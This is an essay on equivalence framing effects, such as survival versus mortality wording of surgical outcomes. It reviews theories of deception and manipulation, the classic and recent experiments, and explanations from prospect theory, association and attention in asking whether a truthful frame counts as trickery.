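# Equivalence Framing Effects and Whether Truthful Frames Count as Trickery

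## What an equivalence framing effect is, and what it would mean to call one a trick

An equivalence framing effect is a systematic difference in people's judgements or choices between logically equivalent wordings, each of which a listener could derive from the other. In the usual example, a doctor describing an operation can truthfully say either "90 of 100 patients survive" or "10 of 100 die". *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* discusses a version in which the patient is more likely to consent after the survival wording than after the mortality wording. Psychologists have studied such effects since the early 1980s, mainly for what they reveal about human rationality. Philosophers and bioethicists have asked whether a doctor who picks the survival wording because it will win consent has tricked the patient, although every word was true.

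### Frames and logical equivalence

The word "frame" has more than one sense in this literature. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who brought it into decision research in 1981, used it to mean "the decision maker's conception of the acts, outcomes, and contingencies" (quoted in Grüne-Yanoff's *Framing*, 2016). They held that this conception depends partly on the wording of the problem and partly on the person's own norms and habits. Researchers in political communication more often use "frame" to mean the wording itself. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes frames in thought from frames in communication, and points out that even the right words may fail to produce the intended thought. The second sense is more useful for the doctor's case, so a frame here is one of several ways of wording the same option or fact. A gain frame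 states the good part of an outcome (the survivors), and a loss frame states the bad part (the deaths). The doctor controls only the words, and much of the argument about trickery depends on how the patient interprets them.

Two statements are logically equivalent when they are true in exactly the same situations. The doctor's two sentences are equivalent only if each of the 100 patients counts as either a survivor or a death over the same period, and the numbers are exact. These conditions usually go unstated. If S is the number of survivors, "90 survive" means S = 90 and "10 die" means 100 − S = 10, which is the same claim. But if a listener takes a bare number to mean "at least" that number, the survival wording means S ≥ 90 and the mortality wording means S ≤ 90. The two wordings are then not equivalent, and a patient would have good reason to prefer the operation under the survival wording.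 BMJ's *How treatment framing can mislead* (2024) reports work by the psychologist David Mandel in which a significant proportion of people read outcome numbers this way.

Equivalent wordings matter to decision theory because of description invariance, the principle that preferences should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions a person hears. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, quotes Tversky and Kahneman's formulation, that "the preference between options should be independent of their description". The principle is appealing because a patient who would accept an operation at 90% survival and refuse it at 10% mortality seems to be responding to something other than the operation. Tversky and Kahneman considered the principle so secure, and its violations so robust, that they thought no single theory could describe both how people choose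 and how they ought to. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, dispute that the principle is secure, arguing that it holds only under assumptions that real choices often fail to meet.

### Three types of framing, and one that is often not equivalent

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, introduced the typology that most researchers still use. They thought the early literature looked contradictory because people had used one name for manipulations that work differently.

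- *Attribute framing* describes a single feature of a single thing: ground beef is "75% lean" or "25% fat".
- *Risky-choice framing* words a choice between a sure option and a gamble: with 600 lives at stake, 200 saved for certain or a one-third chance of saving everyone, against 400 dead for certain or a two-thirds chance that everyone dies.
- *Goal framing* states the consequences of acting or of not acting: "If you quit smoking, you'll reduce your risk of lung cancer", or "If you don't quit smoking, you won't".

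Writers sometimes classify the same case differently. Grüne-Yanoff treats a surgeon's 70% chance of survival, redescribed as a 30% chance of dying, as a case of risky-choice framing, whereas McKenzie and colleagues treat survival and mortality rates as the model case of attribute framing. The second classification fits better if the surgeon is describing one operation on one dimension. If she also offered a safer treatment with a modest but certain benefit, and described the outcomes of both treatments in terms of survivors or both in terms of deaths, the patient would face a risky-choice problem. The classification matters because a theory about people's appetite for gambles does little to explain framing effects in descriptions of ground beef.

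Goal framing differs from the other types because its two messages are not logically equivalent. Collins, Krzyżanowska and Hahn, in *Framing in context*, observe that they have the form "If you A, you will C" and "If you do not A, you will not C", which are not equivalent on any account of conditionals. Regular swimmers are physically active, for example, but so are some people who run instead. Listeners sometimes infer the second message from the first. A child promised ice cream for doing the dishes will assume that no dishes means no ice cream, but the child is guessing what the parent means, since the sentence doesn't logically imply it.

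Collins and colleagues also showed that people respond to the difference. They asked 716 participants to rate a message recommending a swab test for an invented disease. When other effective tests were available, ratings of the negative message ("If you don't take a swab test, you will not know early…") fell by 2.2 points on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the positive message barely changed. This is the expected result if only the negative message implies that the swab is necessary.

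The usual pair of goal frames differs in another way. *Why it is good to communicate the bad* sets out four messages: obtain a gain by acting, avoid a loss by acting, forgo a gain by not acting, and suffer a loss by not acting. Researchers expect the strongest effect from contrasting the gain from acting with the loss from not acting, which changes both the consequence and the behaviour. A campaigner who switches between these two messages therefore makes a different claim, which may be false, and the ordinary questions about honesty apply to it. The doctor's case is harder because she makes the same claim either way.

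### Emphasis framing

Most of what journalists and politicians call framing is emphasis framing. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes equivalence frames, which present one aspect of an issue in logically equivalent ways (two-thirds of voters favour a policy, or one-third oppose it), from emphasis frames, which select different aspects. A politician speaking about homelessness may focus on the children who lose a safe place to live or on the cost of running shelters. Both accounts may be true, but neither follows from the other. Brugman reports that, in an earlier review, about nine in ten of the frames tested in experiments on political communication were emphasis frames, so much of the evidence about "framing" does not bear directly on the doctor's case.

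The border is less clear than the definitions suggest. Kühberger discusses an example that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez takes from Greek tragedy, in which Agamemnon can describe the same killing as obeying the goddess Artemis or as murdering his daughter. Each description highlights a different reason, and Bermúdez thinks a rational person may value the act differently under each. Kühberger doubts that this defence applies to describing a project as having a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure. That doubt seems right, at least as a starting point, because "murder" adds a moral classification that "obedience" lacks, and it is much less clear what "10 die" adds to "90 survive".

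Emphasis framing also draws the familiar complaint that the speaker left something out. A doctor who praises an operation and never mentions the painful recovery has withheld a fact the patient needed. That complaint is hard to make about "90 of 100 survive", because the patient can work out that 10 die. Anyone who calls that statement a trick therefore has to identify some other fault.

### Deception, manipulation and nudges

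The obvious candidate is deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This definition does not require a false statement. When Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", the present tense may have made it true, but it was still deceptive if he meant his hearers to conclude that there had never been one. Philosophers call such a remark a palter. So a doctor who truthfully says "90 of 100 survive" could still be deceiving the patient, but the patient has no obvious false belief. Some philosophers extend deception to include preventing someone from acquiring a true belief, which might cover a patient who never works out that 10 of 100 die. Others answer that such a patient is merely ignorant,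 which is different from being deceived.

Manipulation is a wider notion, and philosophers disagree about how to define it. They typically distinguish it from rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. According to the trickery account, a manipulator tricks a person into a faulty mental state. In deception that state is a false belief, but it can also be an emotion that does not fit the situation, a faulty desire, or attention fixed on something of minor relevance. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, tricks Othello into unwarranted suspicions and irrational passions as well as false beliefs. If this account is correct, a patient could be tricked without believing anything false about the operation.

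Its defenders disagree on two points that matter for the doctor. The first is whose standard decides whether a state is faulty. Robert Noggle, in a 1996 paper, and Claudia Mills hold that the manipulator must be trying to induce a state she herself regards as faulty, while Jason Hanna holds that the state must actually be faulty. Suppose the doctor thinks the patient's dread of surgery is excessive and says "90 survive" to calm him. She is not manipulating him by Noggle's standard, because she is trying to correct his emotion, but she may be by Hanna's if the dread was reasonable. The second point is whether manipulation must go against the victim's interests. Anne Barnhill's definition, unlike Noggle's, adds that the faulty state is typically or likely not in the person's self-interest, which could excuse a doctor who steers a patient towards the better treatment.

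A known objection to the trickery account is that nagging and peer pressure look manipulative but don't seem to involve a trick. The objection matters little here, because a choice between two survival statistics puts no pressure on anyone. A more serious challenge in this case comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who argue that manipulation is hidden influence. Few patients notice that the doctor could have worded the figure differently, so framing readily counts as manipulation on their view, whatever state of mind the patient ends up in and even if the doctor hasn't tricked anyone. The trickery account has the advantage that it explains what has gone wrong in the patient's thinking, which psychologists can investigate.

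The doctor's choice of wording is also a standard example of a nudge, as is putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use the term for an influence meant to steer a choice predictably without removing options or changing incentives much. Calling something a nudge doesn't settle whether it is manipulative, and according to the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, there is no consensus on which psychological mechanisms would make a nudge manipulative.

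### The argument for calling it a trick

With these terms in place, the case against the doctor can take the form of a short argument.

1. The speaker picks a true frame, out of several equivalent ones, for its effect on the listener's choice.
2. The frame changes the choice.
3. The change runs through a faulty mental state: a false belief, an unfitting emotion or desire, or misplaced attention.
4. So the speaker tricks the listener.

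The step from the premises to the conclusion relies on the trickery account. Premise 1 excludes the doctor who says "90 survive" out of habit. It may exclude too much, since Marcia Baron has argued that a person can manipulate through recklessness about her methods, provided she aims to get her way. Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the classic experiments support it only statistically. Tversky and Kahneman gave the two versions of their 600-lives problem to separate groups and compared the proportions choosing each option. Such a comparison can show that a frame shifts some people's choices, but not that this patient would have refused if the doctor had mentioned the ten deaths.

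Premise 3 is the disputed one, and the framing effect doesn't establish it. Even if description invariance holds without exception, inconsistent responses to two frames show only that at least one of the responses is faulty, not which one. Perhaps the mortality wording provokes excessive fear and the survival wording leaves the patient seeing the operation about as he should. A doctor who chose the survival wording would then have changed the patient's decision by sparing him that excessive fear.

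McKenzie and colleagues go further and argue that people may make no mistake under either wording. They say description invariance assumes that a rational person's preferences are complete, meaning that any two options are either ranked or exactly tied. Yet someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price at which buying and not buying are tied. A patient who has never settled how to weigh a small risk of death against years of pain could be in the same position about the operation. He might then consent under one frame and refuse under the other without choosing wrongly either time. The principle also assumes that both frames convey the same information relevant to the choice. If a doctor's decision to speak of survivors is a sign that she thinks well of the operation, a patient who is encouraged by it may be reasoning well.

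Whether the doctor tricks her patient therefore depends on how frames work. If "90 survive" sways him because he hears "at least 90" and wrongly concludes that the real figure is higher, she may have deceived him. If the wording acts on his fear, whether she tricked him depends on how much fear a one-in-ten chance of dying warrants. And if he has correctly inferred that she favours the operation, premise 3 fails, even if she chose her words deliberately.

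## What the experiments with people found

The second premise of the argument against the doctor is that the frame changes the choice. The standard evidence for this comes from three experiments in the 1980s. In one, people chose between programmes to fight an epidemic. In another, they chose between treatments for lung cancer, and in the third, they rated ground beef.

### The founding experiments

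In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia the 600-lives problem, a choice between two programmes to fight a disease outbreak. Of the 152 students who read the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the programme that was sure to save 200 people over the gamble. Of the 155 who read the same outcomes as deaths, only 22% chose the sure programme.

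On average the gamble also saves 200 people (one-third of 600), so someone who cared only about the expected number of survivors would have no reason to prefer either programme. Preferring the sure programme is not irrational in itself. Kühberger explains that standard decision theory can account for this preference by assuming that each further life saved adds a little less value. The theory has trouble explaining why most people chose the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other, because the outcomes are the same in both. Tversky and Kahneman also report seeing this reversal among university faculty and physicians, but they give no figures for those groups.

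The lung cancer experiment is closer to the doctor's case. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. In the survival wording, 90 of 100 surgical patients live through the operation and the period just after it, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, all 100 live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Surgery carries an immediate risk but gives a better chance of surviving five years. The mortality wording presented the same outcomes as cumulative deaths, with 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation.

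All three populations found surgery substantially more attractive, relative to radiation, under the survival wording than under the mortality wording. Tversky, who co-authored the cancer study, reported the percentages with Kahneman in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). Radiation was chosen by 18% of the 247 people who read the survival wording and 44% of the 336 who read the mortality wording. These 583 people were about half of the full sample. The experiment also varied whether respondents knew which treatment was which, and whether they saw life expectancies or cumulative probabilities. Both changes affected the appeal of surgery, but they also changed what people knew, so only the switch between survival and mortality wording tests equivalence framing. Some later accounts put the shares choosing radiation at 25% and 42%, perhaps because they average over more of the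 experiment's conditions.

The cancer results also show that gain frames do not always make people cautious. In the disease problem, students who read about lives saved avoided the gamble, but in the cancer experiment, people who read about surgical survivors were more willing to accept surgery, the treatment that might kill them at once. *Numbers do not add up*, a paper on the framing of medical treatments, calls this a reverse pattern and notes that other researchers have found it too. If the doctor wants consent to the operation, the survival wording is more likely to get it.

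Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, studied a simpler case, with no gamble and no second option. They asked consumers to rate several qualities of ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". According to Coglode, a commercial site that summarises behavioural research, 96 participants, half for each label, rated quality out of seven. The "lean" beef received better ratings. The gap narrowed when people tasted the meat, which gave them evidence besides the label. Kühberger cites a 2023 study by Poor and Isaac in which the effect shrank or vanished once people had consumed the product. A patient can't try an operation before consenting to it, so he has to rely on the description much more than a shopper does.

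### Size and replication

Researchers often express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If *d* is 0.5, the average person in the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group. For a choice between two options, a *d* of 0.5 corresponds roughly to 61% choosing an option under one wording and 39% under the other. Researchers usually calculate *d* for such choices by multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π. This gives about 1.2 for the 1981 disease problem, which is a very large effect, and about 0.7 for the cancer percentages.

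The first experiments on an effect often overstate it, because striking results are more likely to be published and become famous. The best pooled estimate comes from the neighbouring field of moral judgement. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that used positive and negative wordings such as lives saved and lives lost. When different people read each wording, the average effect size was 0.50. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies without an effect were less likely to be published, and correcting for it made the estimate smaller. At least for moral judgements, it is therefore more sensible to expect a moderate framing effect, or a somewhat smaller one, than the 50-point gap of 1981.

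For risky choices about lives and money, Kühberger draws on two of his own meta-analyses, one from 1998 and one from 2018 with Alexander Steiger. Most changes to the task, including changes to the kind of risk, the subject matter and the way people answered, altered the size of the effect, but not dramatically, and the effect did not disappear. The evidence is less clear for attribute framing, which includes the ground beef example. Kühberger's impression from the literature is that the effect is robust, but in 2023 he knew of no meta-analysis that gave its overall size. The evidence is weakest for goal framing. Several meta-analyses found very small and mostly insignificant differences between messages about the benefits of acting and messages about the drawbacks of not acting. Those messages are not logically equivalent, so these results are little evidence about the doctor's two sentences,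 but they are a reason not to treat "framing" as a single effect with a single strength.

Recent replications of the disease problem have succeeded. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Otterbring and colleagues reproduced the reversal with both real and hypothetical diseases. Their study is one of four replications of Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper listed in an online atlas kept by the open-science group FORRT. All four succeeded, but at least one concerns how people value information, not the disease problem.

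Later studies examined an imbalance in the original wording. The sure programme mentions only part of its outcome (200 saved, but not the other 400), whereas the gamble spells out both possibilities. The sure programme also mentions the good part in one version and the bad part in the other. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, traced part of the effect to such mismatches. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the work with 1,697 people who closely matched the US census, 477 of whom chose between options with complete descriptions. The earlier results replicated, and a framing effect remained even when the descriptions were complete and matched. But DeKay stresses that the direction and size of the effect depend on these features of the description.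 Researchers and persuaders can therefore produce a large effect by leaving out half of the sure outcome.

Framing effects have replicated better than social priming, the idea that small, irrelevant features of a situation shift people's judgements. Psychologists once reported that a hot cup of coffee in the hand or a dirty desk could change how people thought, even about moral questions. The philosopher Joshua Knobe recalls that many researchers, himself included, took priming and framing as evidence that judgement is radically unstable. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) argues that this view has collapsed, because priming suffered "truly spectacular replication failures" while the research on framing still looks solid. The post is a commentary and doesn't count studies, but the replications of the disease problem support its claim about framing. They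 also make it harder to dismiss the doctor's wording as harmless on the grounds that psychology's surprising findings generally fail to replicate.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Tversky and Kahneman found that wording affected people's choices even when real money was at stake. They told each group that one participant in ten would play for money, and they paid the winners on the spot. One group of 85 considered a game in two stages. The first stage had a 75% chance of ending the game with nothing and a 25% chance of leading to the second, which offered a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. Players had to make that choice before the game began. Another group of 81 chose directly between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The overall chances are the same in both versions, since 25% of 80% is 20%, but 74% chose the $30 option in the two-stage version,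 compared with 42% in the direct one.

The two descriptions here are less strictly equivalent than those in the doctor's case, because the direct one leaves out the stages, but the prizes and probabilities are the same. People evidently did not reduce the two descriptions to a common form even when the payments were real. The sums were small, though, so we can't infer from a 32-point gap over $30 what people would do when their lives are at stake.

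According to Tversky and Kahneman, the framing effect in the cancer study was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among clinic patients. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, especially for the business students, who could certainly subtract 90 from 100. People who can convert one frame into the other may not do so unless something prompts them.

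Working memory, the capacity to hold and process information at the same time, does not clearly predict susceptibility to framing either. Corbin and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with more of it showed a *larger* framing effect, which would be strange if the effect came from a lack of mental capacity. *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* reports a preregistered attempt to replicate this finding with 425 North Americans. In the close replication, working memory did not significantly change the effect of the frame on the disease problem. The original study was too small to support a surprising claim, and the larger one gives no reason to think that people with more working memory are more or less susceptible.

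A framing effect can depend more on what the problem is about than on who answers it. *Human decision-making in medicine*, a dissertation on physicians' choices, includes a scenario in which doctors chose treatments for different groups of patients. The usual framing effect appeared when the patients had haemophilia but not when they were intravenous drug users. Under the survival wording, the share of physicians who chose the risky option differed significantly between the two patient groups.

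McKenzie and colleagues note that the usual pattern in risky choice also changes when the outcomes have low probabilities, or when the problem gives the proportion of lives saved instead of the number. The 1981 experiment used whole numbers and middling probabilities, so a doctor who describes a one-in-a-thousand complication or speaks in percentages can't assume that her patient will respond as the students did.

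### Differences between groups and inconsistency within a person

Each student in the disease experiment answered only one version, so the result does not show which students would have switched. Kühberger counts the roughly three-quarters who chose as predicted under each wording as having shown the effect, and the remaining quarter as not having shown it. The data do not support this reading, because a student who would choose the sure programme under either wording would be counted as showing the effect if he read about lives saved, even though the wording made no difference to him.

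The percentages set limits on how many people would switch. If the two groups were alike apart from chance, 72% of people would choose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, and 22% would choose it when they read about deaths. At most 22% could choose it both times, so at least 50% would move from the sure programme to the gamble. That share could be as high as 72% if everyone who chose the sure programme under the first wording chose the gamble under the second. The 22% who chose the sure programme under the second wording would then all have moved in the opposite direction.

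The same reasoning gives a less dramatic answer for the cancer percentages. Between 26% and 44% of people would choose surgery under the survival wording and radiation under the mortality wording. So even where the group effect is strong, more than half of people would not change their choice in the direction the doctor wants. If she uses the survival wording and her patient consents to surgery, the chance that he would have chosen radiation under the mortality wording is between about 32% and 54%.

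Researchers can observe inconsistency directly only by giving both versions to the same people. Tversky and Kahneman did this with the money game, using a group of 205 unpaid participants. From the choices they list, 83 people took the $30 in the two-stage version and then gambled in the direct one, as predicted, while 21 did the reverse and 101 were consistent. Slightly more than half of the group changed their answer, but the share choosing the $30 differed between the versions by only about 30 percentage points because opposite switches cancel out in group averages. A modest difference between groups can therefore hide a good deal of inconsistency. Some people may have switched only because they found the two options about equally good.

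Seeing that two framings are equivalent sometimes shows which answer was wrong. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people made two choices at once. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most also took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When the choices were separate, 73% of people chose the worse combination and 3% chose the better one. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the options already combined, all of them chose the better one.

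The disease problem is different, because neither programme is better whatever happens. Tversky and Kahneman concede that when someone's answers conflict under the two frames, it is not obvious which one to give up. But they hold that people would want their preferences not to depend on the frame, and will normally reconsider if they discover a conflict.

McKenzie and colleagues report that in recent studies, participants often did not regard different responses to the two frames as unreasonable, and arguments for and against description invariance did little to change their views. The participants may not have fully grasped that the frames were equivalent. But if they had, researchers can no longer justify the principle by saying that ordinary people accept it on reflection.

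Knobe's reaction falls between these positions. He finds the sure programme right in the first version and the gamble right in the second, but he also finds it impossible that the correct answers could differ. He has all three intuitions at once, much as a visual illusion persists after someone measures the lines. On this view, framing effects occur because the wording determines which of several stable intuitions a person consults. That would explain why framing replicates when priming does not, although the participants McKenzie and colleagues describe seem to lack the third intuition, which creates the conflict.

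### Real consultations

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires about diseases the respondents don't have. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions*, Siminoff and Fetting studied actual decisions by 100 breast cancer patients and their physicians about adjuvant therapy, which is given after the main treatment to reduce the risk of the cancer returning. The researchers expected patients to choose more aggressive, non-standard treatment when physicians described the outcomes negatively. They found no significant association between the framing and either the treatment chosen or whether patients accepted their physician's recommendation.

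This is the most direct evidence against premise 2 in the setting that matters, and it deserves weight, but the study could have missed an effect. The physicians followed routines and tended to frame the outcomes in similar ways, so there was little variation in wording to compare. The wordings were also not assigned at random, and a physician may speak differently to a patient who is already leaning towards refusal. The result is compatible with frames having no influence in real consultations, or with an influence that 100 similar conversations could not reveal.

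How often clinicians use framing depends heavily on how it is defined. *How Do Physicians Frame Medical Information in Talks With Their Patients* compared physicians' statements with their bare content and found none that matched. When one physician told a patient "Then you can continue with it", the word "then" counted as framing because it presented the advice as following from the patient's answer. Such a broad definition makes framing universal, but it includes much that has nothing to do with describing outcomes in terms of survivors or deaths. *Examining how goals of care communication are conducted between doctors and patients*, a review of conversations with severely ill hospital patients, found eight studies that reported biased framing, one of which suggested that it was more common when the clinical outlook was uncertain. Some doctors in the reviewed studies acknowledged that they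 ought to be neutral, but observers did not see this neutrality in practice.

For *Nudging During Pediatric Intensive Care Conferences With Family Members* (2024), Olive, Finnsdottir Wagner, Mulhall and colleagues coded transcripts of 70 meetings between physicians and families, recorded at one hospital between 2015 and 2019. Shared decision-making took place in 63 of them, most often about a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe to help a child breathe. The researchers identified 1,096 nudges across 308 decision episodes. Gain frames were the most frequent kind, with 203 instances (18.5%), followed by loss frames with 150 (13.7%). Together, these average slightly more than one gain or loss frame per decision episode.

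Most of these frames need not have been logically equivalent to an alternative the physician could have used. *Ethical Considerations if Doctors Persuade Patients* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes the study's gain frames as stressing the benefits of following a recommendation and its loss frames as stressing the risks of not following it. Those are goal frames, for which meta-analyses find hardly any effect. The researchers studied only what the physicians said and did not test whether a different wording would have led any family to decide otherwise.

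## Explanations from reference points, feelings and attention

According to the third premise of the argument against the doctor, her wording works through a faulty mental state. Judging whether that state is faulty requires knowing which state it is. The oldest explanations assume that "90 survive" and "10 die" give the patient the same information, so any difference in his response must come from what he does with it. He may value the outcome differently, feel differently about it, attend to a different part of it, or summarize it differently.

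### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles, and two years later they used it to explain the disease problem. The theory departs from standard decision theory in two ways. People value an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, the state of affairs they compare it with. They also multiply that value by a decision weight, which differs somewhat from the stated probability.

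The frame affects the choice by setting the reference point. Someone who reads that 200 of 600 people "will be saved" starts from 600 deaths and counts survivors as gains, while someone who reads that 400 "will die" starts from everyone being alive and counts deaths as losses.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory a form that allows exact calculation. The value of a gain or loss x is:

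- v(x) = x^0.88 for gains
- v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, and each further death hurts a little less. The curve is therefore concave for gains and convex for losses. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion: a loss counts for more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. For a gamble with one non-zero outcome, the decision weight for a probability p is:

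- w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61) for gains
- w⁻(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69) for losses

These functions give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. The four parameters are medians from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between money gambles and sure amounts. Nobody measured how these students valued lives, so the following calculation illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

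| Frame | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | v(200) ≈ 106 | w⁺(1/3) × v(600) ≈ 0.336 × 278.5 ≈ 94 |
| Loss | v(−400) ≈ −439 | w⁻(2/3) × v(−600) ≈ 0.564 × −626.5 ≈ −353 |

The gamble's other possible outcome (nobody saved, or nobody dead) has a value of zero, so it adds nothing to the gamble's score. In the gain frame the sure programme has the higher score, and in the loss frame the gamble does, because −353 is higher than −439. Most of the students made these choices in 1981.

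The curvature of the value function is enough to produce the reversal. If the stated probabilities replaced the decision weights, the gamble would score about 93 in the gain frame and −418 in the loss frame, and the preferences would not change. Weighting makes almost no difference in the gain frame, since 0.336 is nearly one-third, but it accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the options in the loss frame. Loss aversion does not contribute to this reversal, although it often appears in explanations of framing. It multiplies the scores of both loss options by 2.25, so without it they would be −195 and −157, in the same order.

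None of this would produce a framing effect if the reference point stayed the same. A person who started from 600 deaths under both wordings would compare 106 with 94 and choose the sure programme both times. On this theory, the frame changes felt value, meaning how good or bad an outcome seems, but not the person's beliefs about how many people will live.

The value curve may also explain why the survival wording favoured surgery in the lung cancer experiment, although applying it to numbers of patients goes beyond what Tversky and Kahneman estimated. Surgery immediately kills 10 of 100 patients and radiation kills none. If the outcomes are counted as gains, going from 90 survivors to 100 adds only about 5 points of value, because the curve has flattened by then. If they are counted as losses, going from no deaths to 10 subtracts about 17 points, because the curve is steepest next to the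 reference point and losses weigh more. The immediate risk of surgery therefore matters about three times as much to someone who hears about deaths. Loss aversion contributes here, since the reduction would be under 8 points without it.

### Evidence for and against the curves

Reference points can affect risk-taking without any words. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one pellet of food or seven. The birds then chose between four pellets every time and an equal chance of two or six. Both options were gains for birds used to one pellet and losses for birds used to seven. The two groups differed much as people do under gain and loss frames. The starlings can't have been responding to pleasant words or a speaker's hints. But their reference points came from experience, so the experiment doesn't show that a word such as "saved" is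 enough to shift a person's reference point.

The theory also implies that the size of the stakes should hardly matter. With a power function, preference depends on the proportion of lives saved, so it should be the same whether 60 or 6,000 lives are at stake. The evidence supports this prediction fairly well. Kühberger reports that DeKay and colleagues, in a large set of experiments in 2022, varied the stakes and several other features of the problem. The framing effect averaged about 26 percentage points and persisted across nearly all the variations.

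The predictions about probability have done worse. Suppose the gamble's chance of saving everyone rises from 25% to 72%, and the share of people saved by the sure option rises to match. With the 1992 parameters, the two options are almost tied in the gain frame at 25%, but at 72% the sure option scores 37% more than the gamble, so people should gamble less as the probability rises. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave 892 people in China a problem of this kind about children made ill by polluted water. Under the standard gain wording, 46% chose the gamble at a probability of 25%, and 57% chose it at 72%. Probability had no statistically reliable effect overall, so the rise may be chance, but the predicted fall did not appear.

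Prospect theory also leaves the ground beef results unexplained, because rating a package of beef involves no gamble.

### Association and feeling

Levin and Gaeth, who ran the beef experiment, favoured a simpler explanation, that positive labels bring positive thoughts to mind and negative labels bring negative ones. "Lean" might suggest health and quality, while "fat" might suggest grease, and the shopper judges the beef with those thoughts in mind. The same process would explain why people rate a treatment more highly when told that 85% of patients survive for five years than when told that 15% die within that time, a result McKenzie and colleagues treat as standard. A patient who hears "survive" may picture going home, and one who hears "die" may picture the operating theatre, though both understand the same statistic.

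On this explanation, the label may direct the patient's attention to different considerations or change his emotions, and either can happen without the other. A person can have mostly favourable thoughts about an operation and still be frightened of it. Kühberger interprets recent work on attribute framing as evidence that labels work mainly through thoughts, because a food label has less effect once people have eaten the food. That evidence isn't decisive, since eating something pleasant also changes how a person feels about it.

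Other researchers give emotion a larger role, even in risky choices. George Loewenstein and colleagues distinguished the emotions people expect to feel after an outcome from those they feel while deciding. Changing the frame doesn't change the outcome, so it is more likely to affect the second kind. According to Kühberger, researchers usually assume that a sure gain feels attractive and a sure loss feels unpleasant, while the gamble, which mixes good and bad, provokes less feeling either way.

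An experiment by Kühberger and Gradl supports this idea. They asked people to evaluate each option in isolation and found that the frame changed evaluations of the sure option but had little effect on those of the gamble. Under prospect theory, both should change, since the gamble's score drops from 94 in the gain frame to −353 in the loss frame. If only the evaluation of the sure option changes, the disease problem starts to resemble the beef problem with a gamble added as a second option.

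In *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* (2017), Gosling and Moutier framed only the sure option. They always described the gamble by the chances of both "keeping" and "losing" the whole initial sum. They found a framing effect when the chance of keeping the money was high but not when it was low, and attributed it to a positive feeling that only the high probabilities produced. They suggest that the disease problem gives a strong effect even at low probabilities because its wording frames the gamble too.

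Attention could also produce framing effects more directly, if people focus on whatever the speaker mentions. A reader who considers only the stated part of "200 people will be saved" sees an option with nothing bad in it. Kühberger explains his own experiments this way. It would also explain why statistical training didn't protect the business students in the cancer study from the effect.

Kühberger concludes that brain imaging can't decide between the theories. A well-known 2006 study by De Martino and colleagues seemed to support the emotional explanation. It found more activity in the amygdala, a region associated with fear, when people chose in line with the frame, and more in a region associated with effortful control when they went against it. The natural interpretation was that the frame provokes a quick emotional response, which people sometimes override. Kühberger cites later studies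 that undermined this interpretation. One found that the amygdala has no direct role in framing. Another found that brain activity during choices in line with the frame resembled that of a resting brain, which suggests that people were making little effort rather than responding emotionally.

Accounts based on association or feeling are easier to test with ratings, because they imply that the pleasantness of the words should predict the choice. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* describes work by Wallin and colleagues in which the difference in perceived pleasantness between the options predicted which one people chose, without any need for a reference point. If an option with an unpleasant word seemed better than a matching option with a pleasant one, that would count against these accounts.

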